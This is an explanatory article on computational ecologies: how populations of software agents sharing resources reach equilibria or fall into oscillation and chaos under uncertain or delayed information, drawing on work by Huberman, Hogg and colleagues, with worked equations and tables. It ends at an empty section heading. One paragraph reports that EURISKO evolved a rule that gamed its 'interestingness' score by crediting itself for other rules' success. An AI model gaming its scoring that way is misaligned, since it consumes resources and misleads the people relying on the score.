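# Computational ecologies: when a system of many interacting software agents is stable

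## What a computational ecology is

A computational ecology is a large collection of programs that share resources and affect one another's results, with no central controller over them. The physicist Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and their colleagues at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in Palo Alto, California, began to work out its mathematics in 1988. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, gives a compact description: a large distributed system whose members each choose in their own time, from local information that may be uncertain and late. Hogg adds that biological ecosystems, human societies and market economies share these features. ("Computational ecosystem" means the same thing as "computational ecology".)

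For example, an office might have 100 jobs to run on two servers. Server A can do 60 units of work a minute and server B can do 40, and each divides its speed equally among the jobs on it. Nobody assigns the jobs to servers, so each job is a small program that checks both servers now and then and picks the one where it expects to run faster. Researchers call the jobs agents, meaning programs that make their own decisions from the information they have. The servers are resources, and a job's speed is its payoff.

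With 70 jobs on A, each gets 60/70 of a unit a minute, about 0.86, while each of the 30 jobs on B gets about 1.33, so a job on A does better by moving to B. At 60 jobs on A and 40 on B, every job gets exactly one unit, and a job that switched either way would drop to about 0.98. This division is an equilibrium, meaning that the shares of agents on each resource no longer change on average, though individual jobs may still trade places.

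The example depends on a payoff that changes with what everyone else is doing. Here it falls as a server fills up. It can also rise with use, as Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, point out; a shared database that its users correct as they go would be a case. Their model also allows for the ways in which a real agent falls short of a perfect one. An agent sees the true payoff plus a random error, and the spread of that error is the uncertainty, σ. Its information is out of date by some delay, τ. And it reconsiders its choice at random moments, at an average frequency that the model calls the re-evaluation rate, α. When σ and τ are both zero, the agents settle where the payoffs are equal, which in the office means 60 and 40. (The next section turns these quantities into an equation for the share of agents on each resource.)

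### Open and closed systems

A scheduler that knew both speeds and the number of jobs could have set up the 60–40 split at once. In *The Ecology of Computation*, a short article for the magazine *The Scientist*, Huberman explains that jobs are left to choose because networks had outgrown central scheduling. In a closed system, a central scheduler with global knowledge controls how the computer runs its programs. In an open system, processes move among workstations, printers and servers as needed, without advance information about which are free. They decide locally, using information that is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent or late.

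Each of those faults can occur in the office without the others. A job on A can measure its own speed but only guess about B, so its information is incomplete. Two jobs can check B's queue at nearly the same moment and get different answers because a batch of work arrived in between. Or a count can be right when B sends it and wrong by the time a job acts on it. Faster hardware shortens that last delay but can't eliminate it, because messages take time to travel. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) connects the problem to common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. Agents that are physically spread out work from old information and cannot attain common knowledge. So a job that sees an empty server can't be sure how many other jobs have also seen it and are about to move there.

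The line between open and closed systems is less sharp in practice than in Huberman's article. *Agentic Hives* (2026), a theoretical treatment of self-organising groups of agents, includes an orchestrator that collects signals from every family of agents and sends out the resource allocation. One of the paper's theorems assumes that the orchestrator has perfect information about what the agents can produce and how they affect each other. This is the closed-system assumption, even though much of the system's activity is local. The paper acknowledges that in practice the orchestrator depends on reports from the agents, so somebody has to design rules that give them an incentive to report truthfully.

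Consumer software now fits the description of an open system too. In 2026 people run personal agents that browse the web, send messages and buy things for them. Agents acting for different people use the same shops and booking sites, and no single scheduler controls them all.

### The 1988 volume

Huberman also edited a book with the same title as the article. *The Ecology of Computation* (1988) collects work on the nature, design and implementation of open systems, and draws on ecology, game theory, economics and evolutionary biology. According to the book's summary, one part covers general issues, including computational ecologies and their similarity to social organisations, another describes distributed systems that people had built, and the last covers programming languages for such systems.

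The contributors were mostly computer scientists, and several had built the kind of system they were writing about. Carl Hewitt argued that offices are open systems. Richard Rashid traced the development of a network operating system through three generations, from RIG to Accent to Mach. Barbara Liskov wrote about a language construct for making distributed programs robust, and Thomas Malone and two co-authors described Enterprise, a scheduler that assigns tasks through something like a market. Alan Perlis, Mark Stefik and Kenneth Kahn also contributed chapters, and Douglas Lenat and John Seely Brown wrote one on why two of Lenat's discovery programs appeared to work. Huberman and Hogg wrote "The Behavior of Computational Ecologies". Mark Miller and Eric Drexler wrote three chapters together, including *Comparative Ecology* (1988), which compares biological, market and software ecosystems,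 and *Markets and Computation* (1988), which proposes using prices to allocate machine time. In the latter, they already expected systems to combine markets with central control, as "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

Miller and Drexler acknowledged that much of this was argument by analogy. They described many of the points in their comparison as initial hypotheses, and suggested that the best test was to run a system and open it to outside contributors. The mathematics began more narrowly, with Huberman and Hogg's 1988 equation for agents that choose among resources using imperfect and delayed information. Kephart and colleagues showed in 1989 that simulations agreed with the equation, and in 1991 Hogg and Huberman described an adaptive scheme that removed the instabilities. The idea had reached economists by 1995 through Huberman and Hogg's *Distributed Computation as an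 Economic System*.

### What the idea borrows from ecology

Miller and Drexler extend the word "ecosystem" to any set of evolving, interacting entities that operate within a framework of rules. Programs that adapt only to a fixed test, and never to one another, form an evolutionary system but not an ecosystem, because the pressures on each program stay as simple as the test's designer made them. Once programs respond to each other, each becomes part of the others' environment. Miller and Drexler say that whether anyone can be confident such a system is stable depends on the forces and feedback within it.

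Several ideas from ecology apply here with little change. Jobs on the same server compete, and agents cooperate when each has something the other needs. A niche is a way of making a living, and competition is strongest among those that share one. For example, if only B had a graphics processor, the jobs that needed it would compete mainly with each other. Populations also grow or shrink depending on their success, but the office example leaves this out by fixing the number of jobs at 100.

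Parasites can also appear in a computational ecology. Lenat's program EURISKO evolved rules of thumb and gave more processing time to rules that scored high for "interestingness". During one run, a rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever other rules had scored well. Much like a biological parasite, it used up resources and contributed nothing.

Computational ecologies differ from biological ones in how new variants arise. In biology, variants come from small, fairly random mutations, and a lineage that would have to get worse before it got better usually dies out first. A programmer can change many parts of an agent at once, and an investor can fund a version that loses money this year. Programs are also easier to copy. *Markets and Computation* notes that a workforce made of copies can expand almost instantly and shrink again without human suffering. A population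 of programs can multiply by a thousand overnight, and its members are often exact duplicates that make decisions in the same way, neither of which is possible for animals.

Another consideration is ownership, on which two contributors to the volume disagreed. Malone had argued elsewhere that computer markets could avoid much of the cost of human ones, since designers can write programs that never take advantage of each other. *Markets and Computation* accepts this for software from one author or one team, but argues that in an open system many people write the programs and have reasons to exploit one another. I think Malone's assumption is reasonable for a single company's servers but hard to defend for the public internet.

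Software can also enforce its rules more strictly than any society or habitat. Human law punishes theft after it happens, but a computer system can make it impossible through encapsulation, which prevents programs from reading or altering each other's contents. Miller and Drexler concluded that processor time, memory and bandwidth need never become a commons, a resource that everyone overuses because the harm falls on others. In the office example, this depends heavily on charging for use. When a 61st job joins server A, it gets about 0.98 units a minute, and the other 60 jobs together lose exactly that amount because A's total speed is fixed. Without a price, the new job has no incentive to take that loss into account. Hogg found a further difficulty that better incentives alone would not fix. Because their information is limited, even agents built for a single common goal can face public-goods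 problems, in which everyone receives a benefit whether or not they contribute.

### Four meanings of "stable"

"Stable" can mean different things for such a system. The narrowest meaning is local stability, in which a small disturbance of an equilibrium dies away. *Power Markets for Controlling Smart Matter* (Guenther, Hogg and Huberman, 1997) gives a physical example. Springs connect 27 weights in a row, and each weight behaves like an upside-down pendulum, so any lean tends to increase. An agent at each weight can push against the lean.

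Local stability is tested with the equations of motion near the balanced position. The eigenvalues of their matrix give the growth or decay of each basic pattern of movement, and if all of them have negative real parts, every small disturbance fades. In the paper's set-up, the springs have strength 1, the damping is 0.1, and the force that increases a lean is 0.2 times the displacement. Without agents, four of the 27 patterns grow. The fastest, in which all the weights lean the same way, doubles about every 1.8 units of time. If each agent pushes back with 0.2 times the displacement of its own weight, the push cancels the destabilising force. The springs and damping then make every small disturbance fade, so the chain is locally stable.

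Recovery from large shocks is a stronger property than local stability, and the same chain can lack it. Guenther and colleagues limited each agent's push to 0.012. The limit makes no difference while every displacement stays below 0.06, so the chain is still locally stable. But when they started it with the middle weight one unit out of place, the average displacement kept growing. Letting the agents pool their power did not stabilize the chain either, but allocating the same total power through a market did. The eigenvalues cannot be used to predict these results because they describe only the chain's behaviour near the balanced position.

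An ecologist may care more about whether all members survive. Miller and Drexler simulated three strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. "Suckers" always cooperate, "con men" always defect, and TIT FOR TAT cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Each strategy's score determines how many players use it in the next generation.

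Over 200 moves, a con man scores 1,000 points against a sucker but only 204 against TIT FOR TAT, while any two cooperators earn 600 each. So con men multiply while suckers are plentiful, but this reduces the number of suckers, and the con men then go extinct. The other two types remain in a steady population. Few people would object to losing the con men, but the extinction could count as a failure if the lost type were the only agent that made backups. The remaining population is also only weakly stable. Suckers and TIT FOR TAT now score the same, so nothing restores their proportions after a small shift, and on these scores a few new con men would prosper again once suckers made up about half of the population.

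Bounded fluctuation is a weaker condition than equilibrium. If the number of jobs on server A swings between 50 and 70 forever, the speed of each job there swings between 1.2 and 0.86, which may be acceptable to the office. But the band must be narrower than 0 to 100, because the number of jobs on A can never leave that range. Even chaos, which is irregular motion from fixed rules in which tiny initial differences grow quickly, would stay within it.

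Youssefmir and Huberman found a system that passes some of these tests and fails others. Their 5,000 simulated agents chose between two resources and among 100 strategies, which differed in the age of the information they used. The equations for a very large population predict that the share of agents using each resource settles to an equilibrium and returns to it after a sudden disturbance. In the simulation, the share stayed near the predicted value for long periods. Then, with no outside shock, it went through a burst of large swings before settling again.

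Bursts of instability occur because many different strategy mixes (the shares of the population that use each way of deciding) keep the resources in balance, so nothing holds the population to one of them. As agents keep switching strategies in search of small gains, the mix drifts at random and occasionally leaves the range that keeps the balance. Youssefmir and Huberman argue that this differs from the ordinary noise of a small population, which fades as the population grows. They also ran a version with 2,000 agents and three strategies at two rates of strategy switching. Bursts came more often at the higher rate but ended sooner, so which rate is more stable depends on whether stability means rarer bursts or shorter ones.

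Whether a system is stable also depends on what is measured. In populations where agents are constantly replaced, no individual is stable, so Briscoe and De Wilde (2012), in *Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems*, define stability as convergence to an equilibrium distribution, in which the proportion of each kind of agent stays the same even as individual agents are replaced.

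However, convergence can take a very long time. *Optimization hardness constrains ecological transients*, a 2025 study, simulated 10,000 random model ecosystems and varied how nearly interchangeable their species were. The time to reach equilibrium rose as a power law as the species became more alike. The study did not simulate software, but a population of near-identical programs may also be slow to settle. Such a system could have a stable equilibrium but never reach it while in use.

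## How agents sharing resources reach an equilibrium

In the office example, 100 jobs with perfect information divide 60–40 between the two servers. Jobs that misjudge the servers settle at a different split, which Huberman and Hogg's equation predicts. The equation tracks a single number, f, the share of agents on resource 1, with the remaining 1 − f on resource 2. Its simplest form assumes that information is up to date, so the delay τ is zero.

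### From single decisions to an equation

Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, α times per unit of time on average. Let ρ be the probability that it prefers resource 1 when it does so. Agents who join resource 1 come from the share 1 − f on the other resource, so they arrive at the rate α(1 − f)ρ. Agents already on resource 1 leave at the rate αf(1 − ρ). Arrivals minus departures simplify to:

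df/dt = −α(f − ρ(f))

The left side is how fast the share changes. If 80% of the agents that reconsider prefer resource 1 and only 60% of the population is on it, the share rises. The share stops changing when ρ equals f. The re-evaluation rate α affects only the speed, so agents that reconsider twice as often reach the same equilibrium in half the time.

The probability ρ depends on f because the payoffs do. G1(f) is the payoff from resource 1 when a share f uses it, and G2(1 − f) is the payoff from resource 2. An agent sees each payoff with a separate random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever resource looks better. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 times σ, and the normal curve then gives:

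ρ(f) = ½[1 + erf((G1(f) − G2(1 − f)) / 2σ)]

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. When the payoffs are equal, ρ is one half. ρ is close to 1 when resource 1's payoff is much higher than resource 2's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. The larger σ is, the larger the difference in payoffs has to be to have the same effect. For example, if resource 1's payoff is 0.25 higher, an agent picks it 76% of the time when σ is 0.25, but only 57% of the time when σ is 1.

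"The Emergence of Computational Ecologies", Huberman and Hogg's chapter in Nadel and Stein's *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems* (1993), counts any measure of performance as a payoff, such as the time a task takes, the accuracy of its answer or the memory it needs. Agents' errors can come from program bugs, rules of thumb that misjudge the options, mistakes in reporting a machine's load, or misread sensor data. The programs may follow fixed rules, but the model treats their errors as random because an outside observer doesn't know the details that produce them.

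### A worked example

Huberman and Hogg use these payoffs in several papers:

G1 = 4 + 7f − 5.333f²

G2 = 7 − 3f₂, where f₂ = 1 − f

Resource 2's payoff falls steadily as more agents use it. Resource 1's payoff rises until about 66% of the agents are using it, then falls because of crowding. The early rise could occur because programs that constantly exchange partial results run better together on one machine than on two machines with a slow link between them.

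Since f₂ is 1 − f, the second payoff can be written as 4 + 3f. The payoffs are equal when 4f = 5.333f², which holds at f = 0.75, where both payoffs are 6.25. They are also equal at f = 0, but the population moves away from that point because the first few arrivals make resource 1 the better choice. With these payoffs, the 75–25 split also gives the highest average payoff, though equal payoffs don't always do so.

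The table shows how likely an agent is to prefer resource 1 at various splits, for two sizes of error.

| Share on resource 1 (f) | G1 | G2 | ρ with σ = 0.25 | ρ with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 6.17 | 5.50 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 0.62 | 6.29 | 5.86 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 6.29 | 6.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 5.98 | 6.70 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

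When σ is 0.25, ρ equals f at about 0.70, so the population settles there instead of at 0.75. When σ is 1, it settles near 0.62.

To see why error pulls the split towards one half, suppose that 75 of 100 agents are on resource 1 and the payoffs are equal. An agent that reconsiders is then as likely to pick one resource as the other, but three times as many agents are on resource 1, so departures from it outnumber arrivals three to one. When σ is 0.25, the share on resource 1 falls to 0.70, where it pays about 0.19 more than resource 2, enough for 70% of reconsidering agents to prefer it. When σ is 1, agents notice a gap less reliably, and the share falls to 0.62, where the gap is 0.43. When σ is 5, choices are nearly random and the share is about 0.53. The office jobs would also shift, from 60–40 to about 58–42 with σ at 0.25.

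The errors reduce the average payoff only slightly, because the payoff changes slowly near its maximum. The average payoff is 6.25 at the best split, 6.23 at 0.70 and 6.13 at 0.62, a loss of 2% even when σ is 1.

Agents without error or delay would settle at the 75–25 split, which Youssefmir and Huberman call a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. The 70–30 split is not a Nash equilibrium, because any agent on resource 2 would gain about 0.19 by moving. The population stays there because as many agents move by mistake as move to the better resource. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

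Both equilibria in the table are locally stable. At the 0.70 equilibrium, one extra percentage point of agents on resource 1 lowers the probability of preferring it by about 3.4 points, so a small disturbance fades at 4.4 times the re-evaluation rate, compared with 1.7 times when σ is 1. Accurate agents correct an imbalance faster, but this sharp response causes problems when their information is late.

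Individual agents keep moving even at equilibrium. With 100 agents and σ at 0.25, the number on resource 1 typically varies by about two on either side of 70. With σ at 1, it varies by about four on either side of 62.

### When agents gain by joining others

Now suppose the resources are two shared databases that both improve with use. The payoff is 4.2 + 2f for database 1 and 4 + 2f₂ for database 2, so database 1 is slightly better when both are used equally. Let σ be 0.75.

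The condition ρ = f now holds at three shares, about 0.08, 0.34 and 0.98. If 20% of agents use database 1, its payoff is 4.6 and database 2's is 5.6. Only 17% of reconsidering agents then prefer database 1, so its share falls towards 0.08. If half of the agents use database 1, its payoff is 5.2 and database 2's is 5.0. About 57% of reconsidering agents then prefer database 1, so its share rises towards 0.98. A share of exactly 0.34 would be in balance, but any small disturbance would send it up towards 0.98 or down towards 0.08.

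There are two stable states, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. The average payoff is about 6.1 in the upper state and 5.7 in the lower one. Agents in the lower state would do better if they all moved together, but any agent that moves alone does worse.

Greater uncertainty can help in this case, whereas in the earlier example it always made the average worse. If σ rises above about 0.85, agents make so many mistakes that the lower state disappears, and the population moves to the better database from any starting point.

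In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, Huberman and Glance (1994) find the same pattern when people decide whether to contribute to a common good. They compare two sets of beliefs. In the first, people expect others to copy them more as cooperation spreads. In the second, people expect a little free riding to go unnoticed once most of the group cooperates. With either set, there are two stable states over a range of group sizes when information is up to date.

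### How long the worse state lasts

The equation describes the average behaviour of a very large population, which never leaves the lower state once it is there. A finite population can leave if enough agents happen to make the same mistake at about the same time. Ceccatto and Huberman (1989) worked out how long this takes. *Diversity and Collective Action* (Huberman and Glance, 1993) sets out the method and applies it to cooperation.

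The method comes from statistical physics and starts with a quantity called the optimality function:

Ω(f) = ∫₀ᶠ (f′ − ρ(f′)) df′

It can be pictured as a landscape. The slope at any point is f − ρ, so the average motion of the population is always downhill. Stable states are the bottoms of valleys, and the tipping point is the top of the ridge between them. Over a very long time, the probability of finding the population at f is:

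P(f) = C exp(−nΩ(f))

Here n is the number of agents and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because n multiplies Ω, a large population ends up spending nearly all its time in the deepest valley, even if that valley is only slightly deeper than the others.

Where there is only one valley, the population returns to the bottom in a time of about 1/α, the average interval between an agent's decisions. Where there are two, a population can be stuck in the shallower one, which is then a metastable state. Most fluctuations carry it a little way up the slope and it slides back. It escapes only when a fluctuation takes it over the ridge. If the ridge is a height h above the valley floor, the average wait is:

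t = constant × exp(nh/σ)

The wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, n, because escape takes a series of unlikely moves whose length is proportional to n. With 100 agents in the database example, the number using database 1 has to climb from about 8 to 34. With 1,000 agents, it has to climb from about 83 to 342, and at every step it is more likely to fall than to rise. The rates at which agents switch imply that each additional 100 agents make the lower state last about 23 times as long, so a population of 1,000 would stay there more than a trillion times as long as a population of 100. If agents made no errors, they would never leave that state.

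The crossing is fast because, past the tipping point, each agent that joins database 1 raises that database's payoff and makes the next arrival more likely. The distance from the tipping point doubles repeatedly, so the crossing time depends on the logarithm of n. If the system starts one agent past the tipping point, moving 30% of the population takes about five doublings with 100 agents and about twelve with 10,000. An observer would see almost no change for a very long time and then a sudden shift, with no outside event to explain it.

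Huberman and Glance simulated groups in which each member decides whether to contribute to a shared good. A member who contributes loses 1 unit and adds 2.5 units, which the whole group divides equally. Members expect their own choice to influence the others, so they contribute only if they think enough others are contributing. The threshold is about a quarter of the members in a group of six and rises to two thirds in a group of twelve, where each member has less influence.

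Huberman and Glance merged two cooperating groups of six. Cooperation was the long-run state for each small group but only metastable for the combined group of twelve. Members' actions had the opposite of the intended effect 7% of the time. In one run, cooperation lasted almost 4,000 time steps and then collapsed abruptly. Across runs, it lasted about 5,000 steps on average, with a range from under 1,000 to over 10,000. When the error rate rose from 7% to 9%, the barrier between the metastable and long-run states became 21% lower, and collapse typically came within hundreds of steps.

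Huberman and Glance call the deepest valley of the optimality function the optimal state. The population will spend most of its time there, but its members may be better off in another state. Here, nobody contributes in the optimal state and everyone gets about 0, while full cooperation would give each member 1.5. In the merged group, the metastable state was the one worth preserving, so a designer would want the ridge to be as high as possible.

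Later work suggests that long-lived temporary behaviour is common. Ferraioli and Ventre study potential games, in which a single function records the gain whenever any one player improves its own payoff. Sharing resources among identical agents is a game of this kind. The players in their model choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that some patterns of play always last longer than any fixed power of the number of players, as long as behaviour does not become chaotic as that number grows.

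Describing such a system only by its final state can therefore be misleading. Bervoets and Faure (2025), in *Pre-Convergence Behavior and Quasi-Stationary Distributions*, argue this for economic models in general and develop a method for finding where a random process spends its time before it converges. Their examples include online reviews and the persistence of false beliefs. For the 1,000 database users, the practical forecast is the lower state, even though they would eventually end up in the upper one.

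### What the model assumes

The equation assumes a fixed number of agents, but programs often finish and disappear. Huberman and Hogg point out that owners usually want their programs to finish quickly, and that in a parallel search the first program to find the answer may shut down the others. If departures are equally likely on both resources and each replacement chooses in the same way as an existing agent, this turnover only makes the population behave as though α were higher. Growth in the number of agents, however, can change the equilibrium. If the office had 500 jobs on the same servers, each would run at about a fifth of its former speed, and an error of 0.25 would be much larger relative to those speeds. The share on server A would fall from 58% to about 55%.

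The number of agents also has to be large. *Beliefs and Cooperation* states that its equations describe an infinitely large group, and that the method of valleys and ridges shows how the wait grows with group size but not how long it lasts, so Huberman and Glance needed simulations. *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game* (2021), which models people drawing on a common resource, also states that with few players, random variation may push a system away from the stable equilibrium that the large-population equations predict.

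Another assumption is that every agent has the same options and preferences. If a fifth of the agents in the worked example could use only resource 2, the other 80% would still be enough to fill resource 1 to the ideal 75%. But with σ at 0.25, resource 1's share would settle at about 66%, down from 70%.

Differences in preference can matter more when there are two stable states. Huberman and Glance gave the twelve members slightly different thresholds, with a spread equal to the existing error, and the average time before cooperation collapsed fell from about 5,000 steps to 1,300. Small differences like these act as extra noise, but large ones can create new stable states. When they divided twelve members into three subgroups with thresholds of about 13%, 47% and 80%, cooperation rose from none to full in three separate jumps.

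The model has no network either, so every agent responds to the same overall split. Huberman and Hogg partly justify this by noting that programs can exchange messages over any distance, so physical neighbours need not matter most. But an agent may know about only a few others. An agent that estimated the split from ten others chosen at random would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. If it drew a new random sample each time, this would mostly add to the error. Fixed groups of contacts are harder to fit into the equation. If a database's value to an agent depended on how many of its contacts used it, one cluster could settle on database 1 and another on database 2, and no single value of f would describe both clusters.

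The assumption that agents reconsider at random moments has the largest effect on the worked example. Suppose instead that all agents reconsider at once, in rounds, each using the split from the previous round. With σ at 0.25 and a start at 0.72, just above the equilibrium of 0.70, the share on resource 1 goes to 0.63, then 0.88, then 0.05. The equilibrium is in the same place but is no longer stable, because all the agents react to the same imbalance and together overcorrect it. Small disturbances would fade only if fewer than about 45% of the agents reconsidered in each round.

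Agents that learn from past payoffs can overreact in a similar way. According to *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, chaos is inevitable in almost any game with two shared resources if players remember all past outcomes and adjust strongly enough to them. Giving less weight to older outcomes can replace chaos with a regular alternation between two states. In Huberman and Hogg's model, random timing avoids such swings as long as agents see the results of earlier moves immediately, because only a few agents move at any moment and the next to decide can take those results into account.

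## How out-of-date information causes oscillation and chaos

Agents that decide one at a time can still overcorrect if their information is old. Suppose each of the 100 office jobs reconsiders once a minute on average, judges the servers' speeds perfectly, and sees figures that are one minute out of date. Server A has had 70 jobs for some time, so B is faster, and every job that reconsiders picks B. After about nine seconds A is down to 60 jobs, which is the right number. But jobs keep leaving for another minute, until the figures show this, and by then A has only 22 jobs.

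The jobs overshoot again when they return. The figures now show that A is nearly empty, so jobs move back to it. A's load passes 60 and reaches 85 a minute later. From then on it swings between 22 and 85 about every three minutes. If the figures were only six seconds old, it would swing between 54 and 64. A shorter delay makes the swing smaller, but when judgement is perfect, any delay causes some swing.

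The office still gets the same total work done, because both servers stay busy and the average speed remains one unit a minute, but jobs run at uneven speeds. When A is at its emptiest, a job there gets 2.7 units a minute, while a job on B gets 0.5.

### The critical delay

The delay enters the resource-choice equation in one place. Youssefmir and Huberman replace f(t) with f(t − τ) in the choice probability:

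df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

The first f is current because agents leave from wherever they actually are, and only their information about the payoffs is old. The delay can make the equilibrium unstable, but it doesn't move it, because an old count of an unchanging share is still correct.

To find out when, let x be a small deviation of f from its equilibrium. Near that point ρ is almost a straight line, whose slope is ρ′, so the equation becomes:

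dx/dt = −αx(t) + αρ′x(t − τ)

Solutions have the form e^(λt), and substituting this gives the condition on λ:

λ + α − αρ′e^(−λτ) = 0

A disturbance fades if every λ that satisfies the condition has a negative real part. When resources are competitive, ρ′ is negative, because a resource becomes less attractive as more agents use it.

If |ρ′| < 1, no delay can destabilise the system. Suppose some λ had a real part of zero or more. Then |λ + α| would be at least α, while |αρ′e^(−λτ)| would be less than α, so the two expressions could not be equal. The result also applies to the stable states of the two databases that improve with use, where ρ′ is positive but less than 1.

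If ρ′ is below −1, a long enough delay does destabilise the system. At the threshold a disturbance neither grows nor fades, so λ is purely imaginary and can be written iω, where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. Comparing the sizes of the two sides gives ω = α√(ρ′² − 1), and comparing the real parts gives cos(ωτ) = 1/ρ′. Together they give the critical delay:

τ_c = arccos(1/ρ′) / (α√(ρ′² − 1))

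The re-evaluation rate α is in the denominator, so stability depends on the delay relative to the average time between an agent's decisions. If agents reconsider half as often, the delay can be twice as long before the system becomes unstable.

The table applies the formula to the two-resource example from the previous section. The slopes and critical delays are direct calculations from Huberman and Hogg's payoffs, not published results.

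| Error (σ) | Equilibrium share | Slope ρ′ | Critical delay, in mean times between decisions | Average payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | −8.83 | 0.19 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | −3.41 | 0.57 | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −1.59 | 1.81 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.70 | none | 6.13 |

When σ is 0.25, the share returns smoothly after a small disturbance if the delay is below about 0.10 of the mean time between decisions. Between 0.10 and 0.57, it overshoots a few times and then settles. Above 0.57, the overshoots grow, but not forever, because the share has to stay between 0 and 1. The share has no other equilibrium to settle at, so it keeps moving. When σ is 1, the share may overshoot, but it settles however long the delay is.

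More precise estimates can make a delayed system less stable. Agents with small errors react to small differences in payoff, and because they all react to the same differences, the population responds sharply to a situation that has already changed. Less accurate agents spread their choices more widely. In this example, the system becomes stable at every delay once σ passes about 0.75, and average payoff falls only slightly.

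The trade-off is not always this favorable. In the office, with σ at 0.25 and one decision a minute, the critical delay is about 25 seconds. For the office to be stable at every delay, the jobs' errors would need a spread of about 1.1 units a minute, which is more than the speed they are trying to estimate. It would be better for the jobs to decide less often. If each reconsidered every five minutes, the office could tolerate figures about two minutes old, though it would take longer to adjust when a server slowed down.

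### From regular swings to chaos

In *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989), Kephart, Hogg and Huberman compared the theory with simulations of individual agents. As the theory predicted, some populations settled, some kept oscillating, and some moved chaotically.

Randomness in the simulations makes such a prediction harder to test. Each run contains random decisions, so two runs with the same settings gradually drift out of step, and averaging many runs wipes out the oscillation. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* cites Kephart and colleagues on this problem and recommends comparing each run with the theory separately, then averaging the results.

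The chaos depends on the shape of the payoffs as well as on the delay. In the two-resource example, resource 1's payoff rises with use before crowding brings it down. When resource 1 is almost empty, both resources have payoffs of about 4, so agents that reconsider split roughly evenly. When it is about 38% full, it looks much better than resource 2, and nearly all of them choose it. When it is almost full, nearly all of them avoid it. The size of each swing therefore depends closely on how far the previous one went, and small differences between swings can grow.

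Youssefmir and Huberman simulated a system with these payoffs and σ at 0.25. In one run, 99% of the agents started out using information that was five mean decision times old, almost nine times the critical delay. The share of agents using resource 1 changed chaotically at first. It settled only because agents could switch to information of other ages, a remedy the next section explains.

The office servers' payoffs have no such hump, because a server always gets slower as it fills. A lower count in the old figures therefore always attracts more jobs. John Mallet-Paret and George Sell proved in 1996 that a single equation with one delay and this kind of one-directional feedback cannot produce chaos. A large population of identical office jobs could oscillate regularly for ever, but it would need, for example, several delays or a payoff that rises with use to become chaotic.

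Large swings need not be chaotic even where the payoffs do have a hump. If the agents in the two-resource example reconsider in simultaneous rounds with σ at 0.25, the share on resource 1 falls within about a dozen rounds into a repeating cycle of 50%, 97% and almost 0%. The average payoff over the cycle is about 5.2. Agents with σ at 1 would settle at 0.62 under the same rounds and earn 6.13, so here the less accurate population does better by a wide margin. (A 2026 experiment in which language models choose between two servers comes up in the section on agents that decide alike.)

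Agents that learn gradually can also oscillate or become chaotic when their information is out of date. In *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information*, each of two agents decides whether to join the other in a group and which action to take. After every win or loss, it slightly adjusts the probabilities of its choices, using old information about the other agent's probabilities. In one game, the oscillations faded with a delay of 100 steps but persisted with a delay of 150. In another experiment, a much longer delay led to the onset of chaos. The product of the delay and the learning rate determined the predicted behaviour, so slower learners could tolerate older information. Similarly, agents in Huberman and Hogg's model can tolerate older information if they reconsider their choices less often.

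### Differing needs and clever rules

Kephart, Hogg and Huberman also found that populations whose agents had differing needs were more stable than uniform ones. A possible explanation follows from the equation. Suppose that each agent in the two-resource example has a fixed preference for one resource or the other, worth some amount of payoff, and that these preferences are normally distributed around zero. A small change in the payoffs then changes the choices of only those agents that were nearly indifferent. For the population as a whole, this affects the slope in the same way as extra error. With σ at 0.25, preferences with a standard deviation of about 1 would make the system stable at every delay.

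For the agents, however, differing needs are much better than error, because an agent with an unusual need gets a resource that suits it, while an agent that misjudges a resource ends up with one that suits it less well. A designer who wants a flatter response would do well to look for real differences among the jobs before adding noise to the agents' information.

In the 1989 study, overly clever decision rules could themselves cause chaos. Agents that follow trends illustrate the danger. Such an agent looks at the delayed share and how fast it was changing, then assumes that it kept changing at that rate until now. If the share was 0.72 and falling by 0.05 per unit of time, an agent with a delay of 0.4 would estimate that it is now 0.70.

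This rule works well for slow changes, but its effect on the critical delay depends on how many agents use it. In the two-resource example with σ at 0.25, the critical delay is 0.57 if no agents extrapolate. It rises to about 0.63 if a fifth of them do, because those agents begin to turn back before the others, but falls to 0.48 if half do and 0.28 if all do. Extrapolation exaggerates rapid movements, and when most agents extrapolate, their own reactions make the movements rapid.

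*Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (1990), by the same three researchers, examines whether agents could avoid oscillation and chaos by estimating the present state of the system. It compares two kinds of agent, with names borrowed from finance. "Technical analysts" look for patterns in the system's past behaviour. "System analysts" infer what the other agents are doing now from a model of how they make decisions.

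Technical analysts and system analysts could both improve performance when their predictions were good enough. Technical analysts responded to the system's behaviour but couldn't account for their own effect on it, so a pattern that held while few agents were using it could disappear once many did. System analysts performed extremely well with very accurate information about the other agents, but could perform very badly when it was even slightly wrong. Kephart and colleagues got good results from a hybrid that kept a model of the other agents and corrected it using the system's observed behaviour.

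Prediction therefore helps most when only a few agents do it, or when each predicting agent has an accurate model that includes the other predictors. The second condition is hard to meet in an open system, because an agent cannot know how other people's programs decide, and their owners may change them at any time.

### Old reports about busy servers

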